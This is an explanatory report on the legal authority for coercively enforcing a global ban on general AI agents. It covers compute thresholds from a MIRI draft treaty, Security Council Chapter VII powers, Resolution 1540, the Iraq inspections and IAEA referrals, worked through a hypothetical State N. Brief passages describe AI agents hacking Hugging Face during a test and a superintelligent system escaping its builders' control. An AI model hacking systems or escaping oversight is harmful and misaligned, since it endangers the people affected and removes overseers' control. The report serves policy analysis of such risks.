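# Legal authorization for enforcing a global ban on general AI agents by coercion

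## What a ban on general AI agents would forbid, and why enforcing it needs legal authority

A global ban on general AI agents would prohibit developing or deploying AI systems that pursue goals on their own across many kinds of task. Tools, meaning systems that answer or act within one bounded task, would stay lawful. No such ban is in force as of December 2026. So far there are only a handful of essays and petitions, a draft treaty and a bill in the US Congress. If a ban did grow out of these, sooner or later a state would refuse to join, or would join and cheat. Other states would then have to tolerate its project or stop it against that state's will.

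Stopping it means coercive enforcement, which is pressure the target has not consented to, ranging from sanctions and the seizure of computer chips to sabotage and military strikes. Much of this is unlawful between states unless some legal act or rule, the authorization, makes it lawful. Authorization might come from the UN Security Council, a treaty body that reports violations to the Council as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, a coalition of willing states, or a single state acting on its own judgment. Each of these has to be assessed for both legality, meaning conformity with law, and legitimacy, meaning that those affected accept that the enforcer has a right to act, because a measure can have either without the other.

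### Agents, tools and what the drafts prohibit

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2023, revised March 2025) gives the clearest account of the line between agents and tools. In the essay, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, urged governments to "close the gates" to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its executive summary describes AGI as the combination of high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth and adaptability) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks), all at or above the level of the most capable humans.

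A tool lacks at least one of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* gives examples in a later chapter, *Engineering the future*. A bot that bids in auctions acts on its own but can do little besides bid. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, is superhuman at only that game. An "oracle" that only answers questions is intelligent and general but doesn't act on its own, and Aguirre would allow it with careful management. If a permitted system does act on its own, he wants its developer to guarantee limits on what it can do, by giving a probability of failure and a reason to believe that number.

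The term "general AI agent" is somewhat wider than Aguirre's AGI, because it requires autonomy and generality but no particular level of intelligence. It also covers systems that already exist. In early 2025, Aguirre wrote that AI systems were still capable but narrow, general but in need of constant oversight, or autonomous but limited. By September 2026, the institute was citing a hack that AI agents had carried out that summer against the AI company Hugging Face, during a test run by OpenAI (Aguirre, *Statement*, 2026). A ban on deploying agents would now require withdrawing existing systems as well as not deploying new ones.

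Most drafts do not prohibit agents as such. They prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, or they prohibit large training runs, the computations in which a developer adjusts a model's internal parameters. The most detailed is a treaty text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test for that before the system exists, so the authors count arithmetic operations instead:

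| Size of training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, inspection of code and data, written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site, monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ | Prohibited |

If a developer exceeded these limits without permission, the parties would legally presume that it was trying to build superintelligence, which the treaty is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues compare this approach with the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons; a number leaves less to argue about than a description. They call their figures best guesses that negotiators would revise.

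The draft sets low limits. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times what the draft would allow. Outside monitored buildings, the draft would allow clusters no larger than the equivalent of sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and take roughly a week to perform 10²² operations. At half their rated speed, 160 of them would reach the 10²⁴ limit in 150 days. Those chips would cost about $5 million, so a prohibited training run would not have to be a national project.

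A cap on training is also an awkward substitute for a ban on agents. A very large weather model could exceed the cap without pursuing any goal, although the draft lets its technical body grant exceptions for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology. A developer could also make an agent without any training by adding software that lets an existing model plan and act, and the draft deliberately leaves existing models in use. Aguirre also relies on a substitute. He defines the danger by autonomy, generality and intelligence, but the hard limits he proposes are on the computation used to train and run models. A ban on agents would probably need some proxy of this kind, and this report uses the MIRI limits to test whether a developer has broken the ban.

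### Who is calling for a ban

The broadest appeal is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 71,000 signatures. It asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely, and strong public support. The institute launched the statement on October 22, 2025 (*Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, Bloomberg Law, 2025). The first signatories included the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security advisor Susan Rice (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Future of Life Institute, 2026).

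The calls grew more specific in September 2026, in the week that world leaders gathered at the UN. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged states to act before another warning shot. On the same day, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill that would permanently prohibit superintelligence in the United States. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, so the bill is closer to a ban on general AI than its title suggests. The bill would commit the US government to seek a worldwide ban through agreements, work with allies and export controls. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, but the summary mentions no coercion of foreign states beyond withholding exports. In *Sen. Bernie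 Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) reported that several employees of leading AI companies support the bill but that it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

Governments have asked for much less than a ban. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing, common standards and, possibly, an international institution that could verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross a threshold. None of the Security Council's five permanent members was among the first signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which six governments, including France, and a number of AI companies signed on November 9, commits them to shared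 evaluation and risk management but prohibits nothing. According to Aguirre's account of the UN week, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre himself asked that week for licensing, liability and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, in particular AI that improves itself.

### Why proponents expect to need coercion

Scher and colleagues base their case on the view that a ban on superintelligence could not survive even one gap in coverage, since an uncontrolled system would threaten everyone wherever it was built. The world has lived with gaps in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. The treaty has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear powers lower than it would have been, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired weapons without ever joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United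 States alone stopped developing superintelligence, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

Better methods shorten the delay, because the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen to about a third each year. If that continued, a run of 10²⁴ operations two years from now would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ today. The draft restricts research for this reason, but researchers in a state outside the treaty could continue. The authors expect that the United States and China together could bring in nearly every other state by offering security and access to supervised chips and, where necessary, imposing sanctions. They would reserve sabotage and strikes for any state that still stayed out.

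Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that a ban would need this much force. They start from two premises held by people who want the United States to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and well informed. On those premises, they argue, racing is terrible for the state that does it. Rivals have strong reason to attack the project before it is finished. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also escape the control of the state that built it. If it stayed under control, the few people controlling it could overthrow their own government. Each state should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence, and should race only if it expects others to.

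Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In the paper's illustration, two states get 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race; if only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state puts the chance that its rival holds back at *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so holding back is better whenever *p* is greater than one in nine. The numbers are invented, but they show why the paper argues that imperfect verification could be good enough. On enforcement, the paper quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who wrote in 2023 that governments must "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." It replies that once leaders understood the danger, "the specter of such conflict may be enforcement enough."

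This argument is good for the United States and China but weaker for other countries. It depends on every government sharing the same estimate of the danger. Suppose one government believes that its engineers can control the system, and so values building it alone at 12 instead of 2. It now does better by racing whatever its rival does, so trusting the rival would not stop it. A ban also has to cover close to two hundred governments, and companies whose plans those governments may not know. In this account, states are restrained partly by fear of attack. A government that makes this fear credible by announcing that it would strike is threatening force, which the UN Charter prohibits as well as the use of force, so even enforcement by threat alone needs some legal authority.

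### The steps of coercion and the rules they meet

The mildest step is to refuse exports. States are generally free not to trade with each other unless they have promised otherwise, and most have. Members of the World Trade Organization promise not to prohibit exports to one another, with an exception for essential security interests, though they dispute its limits. Bilateral treaties can add more promises. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, held that the US trade embargo of 1985 violated a commercial treaty between the two countries. The MIRI draft would make refusal a standing policy under which states outside the agreement could not obtain AI chips at all.

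Sanctions go further: they can freeze a state's assets, bar its officials and cut it off from banks. They may breach the same trade commitments, and they also raise the principle of non-intervention, which forbids states to coerce one another over matters each is entitled to decide for itself. In *Nicaragua* the Court declined to treat the embargo and the withdrawal of aid as unlawful intervention. That leaves enforcers considerable freedom to use sanctions, though many governments that have been sanctioned maintain that severe sanctions are unlawful intervention.

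Seizing chips in transit is harder to justify. A state can hold a cargo in its own port under its own law, if its trade commitments allow. On the high seas, a ship is under the jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies, and other states may board it without that state's permission only on narrow grounds, such as piracy. Carrying AI chips is not one of them. If armed sailors board a ship against resistance, that may also count as a use of force.

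To sabotage a project, the enforcer has to enter the target state's territory, either physically or through its networks. Corrupting a training run to make a state give up a lawful project seems clearly to be prohibited intervention. If the operation burns down a data center, most international lawyers would also call it a use of force. They disagree about whether erasing a model without causing physical damage counts as force.

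Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids each state to use force, or threaten to use it, against another state's political independence or territorial integrity. A few lawyers have argued that a brief raid that takes no land leaves both intact, but the prevailing view is that the article prohibits bombing a building in another country. The enforcement article of the MIRI draft would permit such targeted military action as a last resort, as one of the measures that the draft calls Protective Actions.

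### Why a state outside the treaty breaks no rule

Enforcement would be simpler if the target had broken the law first. International law allows a state to respond to another state's breach with countermeasures, which are acts short of force that would otherwise violate its own obligations. For instance, parties to a ban could suspend a trade agreement with a party that cheated.

The ban would not bind a state that never joined it, however many others signed. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without its consent. General international law does not forbid building a general AI agent either. In *Nicaragua*, the United States had complained of Nicaragua's military build-up, and the International Court of Justice answered that no rule limits the level of a sovereign state's armaments except rules which that state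 has accepted, "by treaty or otherwise." If a government may build up its army as it likes, it is hard to see what would stop it from permitting a computation whose purpose may be entirely commercial. A non-party that builds a general AI agent therefore breaks no existing rule, so other states have no breach to justify countermeasures.

Two arguments might support holding states outside the treaty to similar obligations. The first is that a treaty rule can become customary law that binds them too, as parts of the law of war have done. This requires widespread practice by states that regard the rule as law, and a state that objects persistently while the custom is forming stays exempt. The second relies on a state's duty not to knowingly let its territory be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states, which the International Court of Justice stated in the *Corfu Channel* case in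 1949. That duty could apply if an agent escaped and attacked foreign networks. The claim that it applies to a training run before anything has gone wrong is much more ambitious, and no court has accepted it.

Under MIRI's *Summary* of its draft, a state that joins may still withdraw on twelve months' notice. During that period, the other parties may take steps to ensure it lacks the means to build superintelligence. After that, it has the same status as any other non-party.

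A treaty banning general AI agents cannot authorize force against a state that has not joined it, and there are few other legal grounds for force. The Security Council can authorize force or order sanctions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, but China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto either measure. A state may use force in self-defence against an armed attack, but a training run does not obviously resemble one. A state may also consent to force on its own territory, as governments do when they invite foreign troops to help against rebels, but a state that never joined the treaty has not consented through it. Even for states that did join, it is disputed how far consent reaches, in particular whether a government can agree in a treaty to strikes that its successors oppose when the strikes are carried out.

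### An invented case: State N

State N, a hypothetical country, never joined the treaty that contains the ban. A company there begins a 150-day training run that the treaty prohibits. A foreign intelligence service discovers the run on day 30, leaving 120 days before the model is complete. One of the five permanent members of the Security Council protects State N and is prepared to use its veto.

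## The case for authorization by the UN Security Council

State N has broken no rule, because it never accepted the ban. But if it belongs to the UN, as almost every country does, it agreed on joining to carry out the Security Council's decisions, so a single Council vote could legally oblige it to stop the training run. If State N ignored the order, the Council could impose sanctions or authorize other states to use force, which would then not breach the UN Charter. No other body can both bind a state that stayed out of a treaty and make it lawful to attack that state.

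State N's membership in the UN is also the best answer to the complaint that enforcing a ban on outsiders ignores their consent. By joining, State N consented to the Security Council's procedure, though not to this particular rule. Its government may well reply that it joined with wars in mind and didn't expect the Council to regulate computation.

### From a finding to an order

Chapter VII of the UN Charter sets out the procedure. Under Article 39, the Council first has to find that a situation threatens or breaches the peace, or that a state has committed aggression. Until it does, it can investigate a dispute and recommend a settlement but cannot compel anyone. After a finding, or while it is still deciding what else to do, it can use Article 40 to call for provisional measures that leave each side's legal position unchanged, such as a pause in the training run while inspectors visit.

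Article 41 of the Charter covers measures short of armed force, including cutting trade, transport and "other means of communication." *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), by the independent organization Security Council Report, notes that some lawyers read this phrase as covering digital networks. But disconnecting State N would probably not stop its project, because a developer that already has its data and chips can train a model without an outside connection. A chip embargo would also come too late to stop a training run already under way.

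Article 42 lets the Council authorize force if it considers that peaceful measures "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate." It therefore need not try sanctions first if it expects them to fail, which matters with 120 days left. The article refers to "air, sea, or land forces," and Security Council Report describes a disagreement over whether the Council could also authorize a forcible cyber operation. The founders expected members to put troops at the Council's disposal under Article 43, but no state ever concluded the necessary agreement, so in practice the Council authorizes states that volunteer. Even with Council authorization, some government must be able and willing to stop State N.

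Under Article 25 of the Charter, members agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions. Under Article 103, their Charter obligations prevail over their obligations under any other international agreement. In 1992, after the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland, the Council ordered Libya to surrender the suspects. Libya argued that an aviation treaty allowed it to try them itself. The International Court of Justice declined to protect Libya because, on a preliminary view, the Council's order prevailed over the treaty. An order to stop supplying State N with chips would override the supplier's trade commitments in the same way.

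Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters of domestic jurisdiction, but it exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII. State N therefore could not avoid such measures by objecting that what its companies compute at home is a domestic matter. It could not easily appeal to a court either. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004) wrote in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a Chatham House briefing, that lawyers dispute whether any court can review the Council's decisions. They concluded that states would have to treat a resolution as valid unless the International Court of Justice took up such a case.

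Authorization by the Security Council requires nine of its fifteen votes under Article 27 of the UN Charter, including the "concurring votes" of the five permanent members. A permanent member's vote against a decision blocks it, but by long practice, which the International Court of Justice accepted in 1971, an abstention does not.

### Whether an AI project could be a threat to the peace

The Charter does not define a threat to the peace. Security Council Report describes the Council's findings as fundamentally political, which leaves the members great latitude. In 1992 their heads of state and government declared the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction a threat to international peace and security. In 2001, after the September 11 attacks, the Council found the same of any act of international terrorism. In 2014 it found that the "unprecedented extent" of the Ebola outbreak in Africa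 was a threat. But in 2020 it called COVID-19 only "likely to endanger" peace, a phrase from the part of the Charter on the peaceful settlement of disputes, where the Council has no power to compel.

The closest precedent is weapons proliferation, where the Council has treated a capability as a threat before anyone has used it. In 2006 it ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, even though Iran said it was producing fuel for power stations. A company in State N would presumably offer a similar civilian explanation for its training run.

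The comparison is imperfect, however, because governments and experts disagree about whether a general AI agent would be dangerous at all, while nobody on the Council doubted what a nuclear weapon could do. In the nuclear cases, the Council could also build on the nearly universal Non-Proliferation Treaty. A finding about AI would be much easier to defend once most states had accepted the ban, or after an agent had caused serious harm across borders. Proponents of a ban want to act before such harm, so they would be asking for the finding when the evidence for it was weakest.

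The Council has done little to prepare for that argument. In September 2026, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* listed five gaps in the Council's readiness. One is that the implications of AI for findings under Article 39 "remain underdeveloped." Another is that the Council has no structured access to technical expertise on AI risks. The center was mainly concerned with AI in conflict, such as algorithmic targeting, disinformation and cyber operations. The Council would have to go further and decide whether merely building a system can threaten the peace, with little help from its past debates.

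Those debates have been frequent but cautious. Security Council Report counted 23 meetings on technology between 2016 and 2025, nearly two-thirds of them informal, and the Council held another informal session on AI in September 2026. Its first formal product on the subject, in October 2024, was a presidential statement, which requires consensus. Earlier drafts apparently encouraged the Secretary-General to cover scientific advances in reports to the Council and mentioned expert advice, but members removed both. They also removed a reference to anticipating the effects of scientific developments, which the Council would have to do to make a finding against an unfinished AI system.

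At the Security Council's open debate in September 2025, Yoshua Bengio told members that AI could surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, and he listed loss of human control among the risks, according to the United Nations' summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. The US representative called "so-called 'existential risks'" an ideological fixation and rejected centralized international control of AI. Russia questioned whether AI as a general theme fell within the Council's mandate. Poland's president did want the Council to lead on rules, but for the use of AI in armed conflict.

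Even sympathetic Council members have avoided the question of who should govern AI. In a joint statement on December 31, 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece committed to following the implications of AI for peace and security but took no position on AI governance. The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, attributed the careful wording to divisions over whether the Council should have any role in AI governance.

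So the legal obstacle is fairly small. If nine members voted that State N's project threatened the peace and no permanent member vetoed the decision, few lawyers could point to a rule that the Council had broken. Winning that vote would be the hard part. The NYU center reached a similar view of the Council's work on AI in general, finding that the Council mostly has the machinery but lacks the political will to adapt it.

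### Resolution 1540 as a model for a general rule

The Council could also act before any State N appears, by imposing a general duty on every country. It did this for weapons of mass destruction in *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, which it adopted unanimously under Chapter VII. The resolution calls the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a threat to the peace and gives all states three duties. States must not support private groups or individuals that seek these weapons. They must pass and enforce laws that forbid such actors to make, acquire or use them. They must also control the relevant materials at home, through accounting, physical protection, border checks and export licensing.

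Existing treaties dealt mostly with states, but terrorists and traffickers were becoming interested in the same weapons. A new treaty to close this gap would have taken years, while the Council process took several months. The United States and the United Kingdom first discussed a draft with each other, then brought in the other permanent members, and only then showed it to the rest of the Council.

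At an open meeting six days before the vote, more than thirty states outside the Council commented on the draft. Many objected that fifteen governments were writing law for everyone else. India's representative accepted that the matter was urgent but complained that the Council would both define the rules and supervise them, and asked "who will monitor the monitors?" India also feared that the Council would upset its balance with the General Assembly, where every member has a vote.

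The objection is based on a real change in the Council's behavior. In *The Security Council as World Legislator*, Marschik (2005) traced the growth of the Council's powers through the 1990s, when it set up war crimes tribunals, drew a border and ran territories. He argued that these actions were all still tied to particular conflicts. Resolution 1373 in 2001 was different because it obliged all states to act against terrorism in general. Resolution 1540 was the second such resolution, and one against general AI agents would be another.

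Defenders of the resolution can cite the Charter's wording, since nothing in Articles 39 or 41 confines the Council to one country or one crisis. They could also argue from urgency, because a treaty might come too late to prevent the danger. The United Kingdom denied that the Council was legislating and presented the resolution as a cooperative way to strengthen existing treaties. That description is hard to reconcile with a text that requires every parliament to pass criminal laws. The argument from urgency is better, and it also applies to AI if one accepts that dangerous systems are close.

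Twenty years later, the objectors seem to have prevailed politically, though not legally. Wang (2025), in *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council*, rejects the idea that the Council has acquired a power to legislate but still treats these resolutions as binding. Wang finds that the Council has largely avoided new ones over the past decade and considers expanding the practice politically impossible at present. Egypt made the same complaint about digital technology in a June 2024 Council debate on cyber threats, when it warned against using the Council to set norms on matters that call for inclusive negotiation.

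In the September 2025 debate, Morocco nevertheless proposed that the Council consider something similar to resolution 1540 for AI capabilities in the hands of terrorists and other non-state actors. This would not reach State N. In a footnote to resolution 1540, the Council defined a non-state actor as one "not acting under the lawful authority of any State." Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst point out that this includes ordinary companies that lack government permission, so State N could exempt its developer from the prohibition by issuing a license. The duty to control materials does apply to everyone, but it requires states to regulate, not to abstain.

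The limit was deliberate, because all five permanent members have nuclear weapons and were not going to vote for a rule against having them. Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, describes how the text narrowed during negotiation to a code of conduct that the five could agree on. Two of them, the United States and China, now lead in AI. A resolution against general AI agents would have to either bind these two as well or openly exempt them.

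Implementation has mostly been slow paperwork. The Council asked states to report within six months and created a committee for no more than two years. It has renewed that committee ever since, and more than a decade after the deadline some states had not filed even a first report. Wang cites a 2016 committee report that worked with 64,076 possible measures, or 332 for each of the UN's 193 members. Such a count can show that many countries have passed new laws, but it doesn't measure how often those laws stopped anyone.

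The committee's members have also brought their other quarrels into it. In March 2026, Security Council Report (2026) found that the committee's expert group had six of its nine experts and that members had not yet agreed who would chair the Council's committees. In *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, the UK government complained that month of "unwarranted objections" that kept the experts from attending outreach events. The resolution was meant to raise standards over many years, so these problems don't make it a failure. But a system in which countries comply at their own pace would be close to useless for a ban that cannot tolerate gaps.

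### Iraq, 1990 to 1998

The Council's fullest attempt to disarm a country against its will followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on August 2, 1990. The Council condemned the invasion the same day and imposed a near-total trade embargo four days later. On November 29, in resolution 678, it authorized states cooperating with Kuwait to use "all necessary means" unless Iraq withdrew by January 15, 1991. Twelve members voted in favor, Cuba and Yemen voted against, and China abstained. A coalition under US command drove the Iraqi army out by the end of February.

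In April 1991, the Council then set the terms of the ceasefire in resolution 687. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometers, and everything it could use to make a nuclear weapon. It had fifteen days to declare what it held. The Council put the International Atomic Energy Agency in charge of nuclear disarmament and created the UN Special Commission to handle the rest. Iraq could sell its oil freely again only when the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed.

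The inspectors had powers that no arms control treaty had granted. They could enter any site without notice, remove documents, take samples, question staff and fly over the country, including in a U-2 spy plane on loan from the United States. Iraq resisted almost from the start. In September 1991, its forces held one team in a Baghdad parking lot for four days after the inspectors found papers on the country's nuclear weapons program.

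The inspections still achieved a great deal. By the commission's own count, it supervised the destruction of 48 operational long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agent. In 1996 it demolished Al Hakam, a biological weapons plant that Iraq had passed off as an animal feed factory. The atomic agency had removed the last weapons-usable nuclear material in 1994.

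The inspectors could not establish that Iraq had no banned weapons left. Until July 1995, more than four years after inspections began, Iraq denied that it had ever produced biological weapons. It had also secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991 without keeping adequate records, so inspectors could not tell whether missing items had been hidden or destroyed. No stockpiles turned up after the 2003 invasion, so Iraq had probably disarmed long before anyone could confirm it.

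Cooperation broke down partly because Iraq stopped expecting a reward. From 1997, US officials made it fairly clear that they would keep sanctions in place while Saddam Hussein ruled, even if he complied on weapons. The permanent members had meanwhile become divided, with Russia, France and China readier than the United States and the United Kingdom to declare parts of the work finished. Iraq closed presidential sites to inspectors and accused the commission of spying. Press reports in early 1999 revealed that US intelligence had used the inspections for its own eavesdropping. Iraq ended all cooperation on October 31, 1998. The inspectors left in mid-December, hours before American and British aircraft began four days of bombing, and UN inspectors did not return for almost four years.

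This history suggests that inspections could help enforce a ban on AI agents, but the conditions they need may be hard to reproduce. Iraq had invaded a neighbor and lost a war, and its main source of income depended on the Council's verdict, whereas State N has attacked nobody. Iraq's biological program is probably the closest technical parallel, because it fit into small buildings that had an innocent explanation. A finished AI model is even harder to account for, since its developer can copy it onto a few drives. Inspectors would do better to reach the project during training, while it still needs many chips running in one place.

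### What an AI resolution would have to contain

Most of the clauses in the sketch below draw on the Iraq case and resolution 1540. The sketch assumes that the Council wants a standing rule for all states, with the training limit from the MIRI draft as the threshold.

| Clause | Possible content | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Unauthorized development of general AI agents is a threat to international peace and security | Resolution 1540, on proliferation |
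| Prohibited activity | No state may conduct or permit a training run above 10²⁴ operations or the deployment of a general AI agent; an annex defines both | Definitions in resolution 1540 |
| Inspection | Inspectors may enter any data center without notice, read chip logs, copy training code and question staff | Resolution 687 and later resolutions on Iraq |
| Measures | A closed list, such as a chip embargo and a freeze on the developer's assets | Article 41 |
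| Force | None without a further vote | British assurance about resolution 1540 |
| Expiry | Measures lapse after twelve months unless the Council renews them | Two-year limit on the 1540 committee |

The definition would probably cause the longest argument. In 2004, drafters first defined missiles and other means of delivery as those "intended" to carry the prohibited weapons, then changed this to "specially designed" to avoid hampering legitimate trade. Pakistan asked who would judge what a missile was designed for. A clause against systems "designed to pursue goals" would raise the same question about nearly every AI product on sale. The sketch therefore uses a threshold number of computing operations, and it also restricts deployment to cover agents built from existing models.

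The wording on force needs even more care, because states can claim more authority than the Council voted to give them. The immediate purpose of resolution 678 was to free Kuwait, but it authorized all necessary means to uphold the Council's earlier demands "and all subsequent relevant resolutions" and to restore peace in the area. It set a start date for this authority but no end date. When the United States and the United Kingdom bombed Iraq in December 1998, they did not ask for a new vote. They argued that Iraq had broken the ceasefire terms in resolution 687, thereby reviving the 1990 authorization. Russia and China rejected the argument. It had some basis, since the ceasefire did depend on Iraq's compliance, but it let two governments decide for themselves that they could resume a war halted seven years earlier.

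In 2004, Pakistan feared that a reference in the draft of resolution 1540 to combating threats "by all means" would later be read as permission to use force. The British representative replied that "any enforcement action would require a new Council decision," and the United States also said that the resolution was not about enforcement. These assurances appear in the meeting record but not in the resolution's operative text. According to Wang, some commentators still expected resolutions 1373 and 1540 to encourage armed intervention under a theory of "implied authorization." An AI resolution could close this gap with a sentence stating that nothing in it authorizes force.

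Such precision might weaken deterrence, because a government considering whether to defy the ban would know that the Council had to vote again before anyone could lawfully strike it. But vague language would make states more reluctant to vote for the resolution, especially those that remember Iraq.

An expiry date would stop a single permanent member from keeping measures in place indefinitely. The embargo on Iraq had no end date, so lifting it took a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto. If measures lapse by default, the states that want to continue them have to win a vote. This protects the target from indefinite punishment and gives it a reason to cooperate. But a determined developer could wait for the measures to expire. The Council could reduce this risk by letting only the sanctions expire and keeping the prohibition and inspections in force.

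### State N before the Council

Suppose the Council has adopted no general resolution when a foreign intelligence service discovers the training run on day 30. That service's government spends a week deciding how much evidence it can reveal without exposing its sources. On day 37 it requests a Council meeting under Article 35, which lets any UN member bring a dangerous situation to the Council. The Council can meet at once, and State N takes part without a vote.

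State N's ambassador argues that the training run is commercial, that State N never signed the ban, and that nobody has identified a victim. The sponsors of the resolution answer that the Council can act on a threat to the peace even if no law has been broken, and that it has found such threats in weapons programs before anyone used the weapons. Several elected members want independent confirmation first. State N offers a guided tour of the data center in two months, when the run will be about two-thirds complete.

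The sponsors can point to occasions when the Council acted quickly. It adopted resolution 1373 seventeen days after the September 11 attacks and imposed an embargo on Iraq within four days of the invasion of Kuwait. But those events were televised, and even then the Council took longer to authorize force. It did so against Iraq 119 days after the invasion and allowed another 47 days for withdrawal, a total of 166 days. State N's developer had 120 days left when the run came to light.

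The sponsors therefore write one draft resolution in which the Council would find a threat to the peace, order State N to suspend the run within 72 hours and admit inspectors, and impose a chip embargo and an asset freeze if State N refused. To win over hesitant members, the sponsors agree to leave the use of force to a later resolution. By day 60 they have eleven votes, two more than they need, but the permanent member that protects State N has not said that it will abstain rather than veto the draft.

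## The case for a treaty body that inspects, finds violations and refers them

Several Council members wanted independent confirmation before voting against State N, but nobody could provide it. A standing treaty body might have done so. States that joined the ban would agree in advance to admit the body's inspectors and answer to its findings, and its specialists would establish what a developer had done before any government had to choose a response.

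Advance consent removes several of the difficulties State N raised. A member that has agreed to inspections cannot call them interference in its domestic affairs. If it exceeds the training limit, it breaks an obligation it accepted, so other members may respond with countermeasures. Routine inspection is also easier to accept than an accusation, because every member's data centers get the same visits whether or not a rival suspects a violation.

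Specialists can also be right when governments are wrong. On March 7, 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons program in Iraq, and that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States and the United Kingdom disagreed and invaded thirteen days later. The inspectors were right, and although their findings didn't prevent the war, they probably made it harder to win the Council's approval for it.

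### From inspection to referral

The IAEA is the usual model for such a body. It checks that states without nuclear weapons do not turn civilian material into bombs, and Article XII.C of its Statute sets out what happens when one of them appears to cheat. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the 35-state Board of Governors. The Board then decides whether non-compliance has occurred. If so, it must call on the state to correct the problem at once, and must also report the case to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

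The Board makes this decision by a simple majority of the members voting, and no member has a veto. The states most advanced in nuclear technology are designated as members, and the General Conference, where every member state has one vote, elects the rest. An AI body built the same way would always include the United States and China, but the other members could outvote them.

The Agency has few penalties of its own. If a state does not correct a violation within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off the Agency's assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment. The General Conference can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote. Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat found almost no other formal sanctions. The Statute gives the Agency no power to authorize force, and its inspectors cannot force their way past a state's guards. The Board stopped most aid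 to North Korea in June 1994, and North Korea left the Agency three days later.

Carlson (2022) points out in *IAEA safeguards* that the agency's members have never agreed on what non-compliance means. He takes it to be a breach serious enough to defeat the purpose of the agreement. Inspectors are unlikely ever to find a finished bomb, so the standard inspection agreement does not require them to. Its paragraph 19 lets the Board report a state when inspectors cannot confirm that none of its nuclear material has been diverted to weapons. Carlson thinks the Board should still have enough evidence to consider diversion more likely than not, and should take any reasonable explanation seriously. An AI treaty would need a similar rule. Otherwise, a developer could gain by wiping its chip logs, because inspectors might never prove that it had exceeded 10²⁴ operations.

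According to *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* (Findlay, 2016), officials and governments have used discretion throughout this process, although on paper each step leads automatically to the next. In 2003, the United States pressed the Agency's staff to describe Iran's conduct as "non-compliance," the word that was supposed to trigger a report to the Council. France, Germany and the United Kingdom wanted to negotiate first. ElBaradei took legal advice and used the word "breaches" instead. Board members are often reluctant to refer a fellow member to the Council and tend to ask for more inspections.

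Some of this discretion is useful. The Board reported Romania and Libya to the Council "for information purposes only," and the Council took no action against either. Romania's new government had disclosed its predecessor's violations, and Libya had agreed to give up its program, so punishing them would have discouraged other countries from confessing. But facts are only partly separated from politics, because specialists write the report and governments vote on whether it shows a violation.

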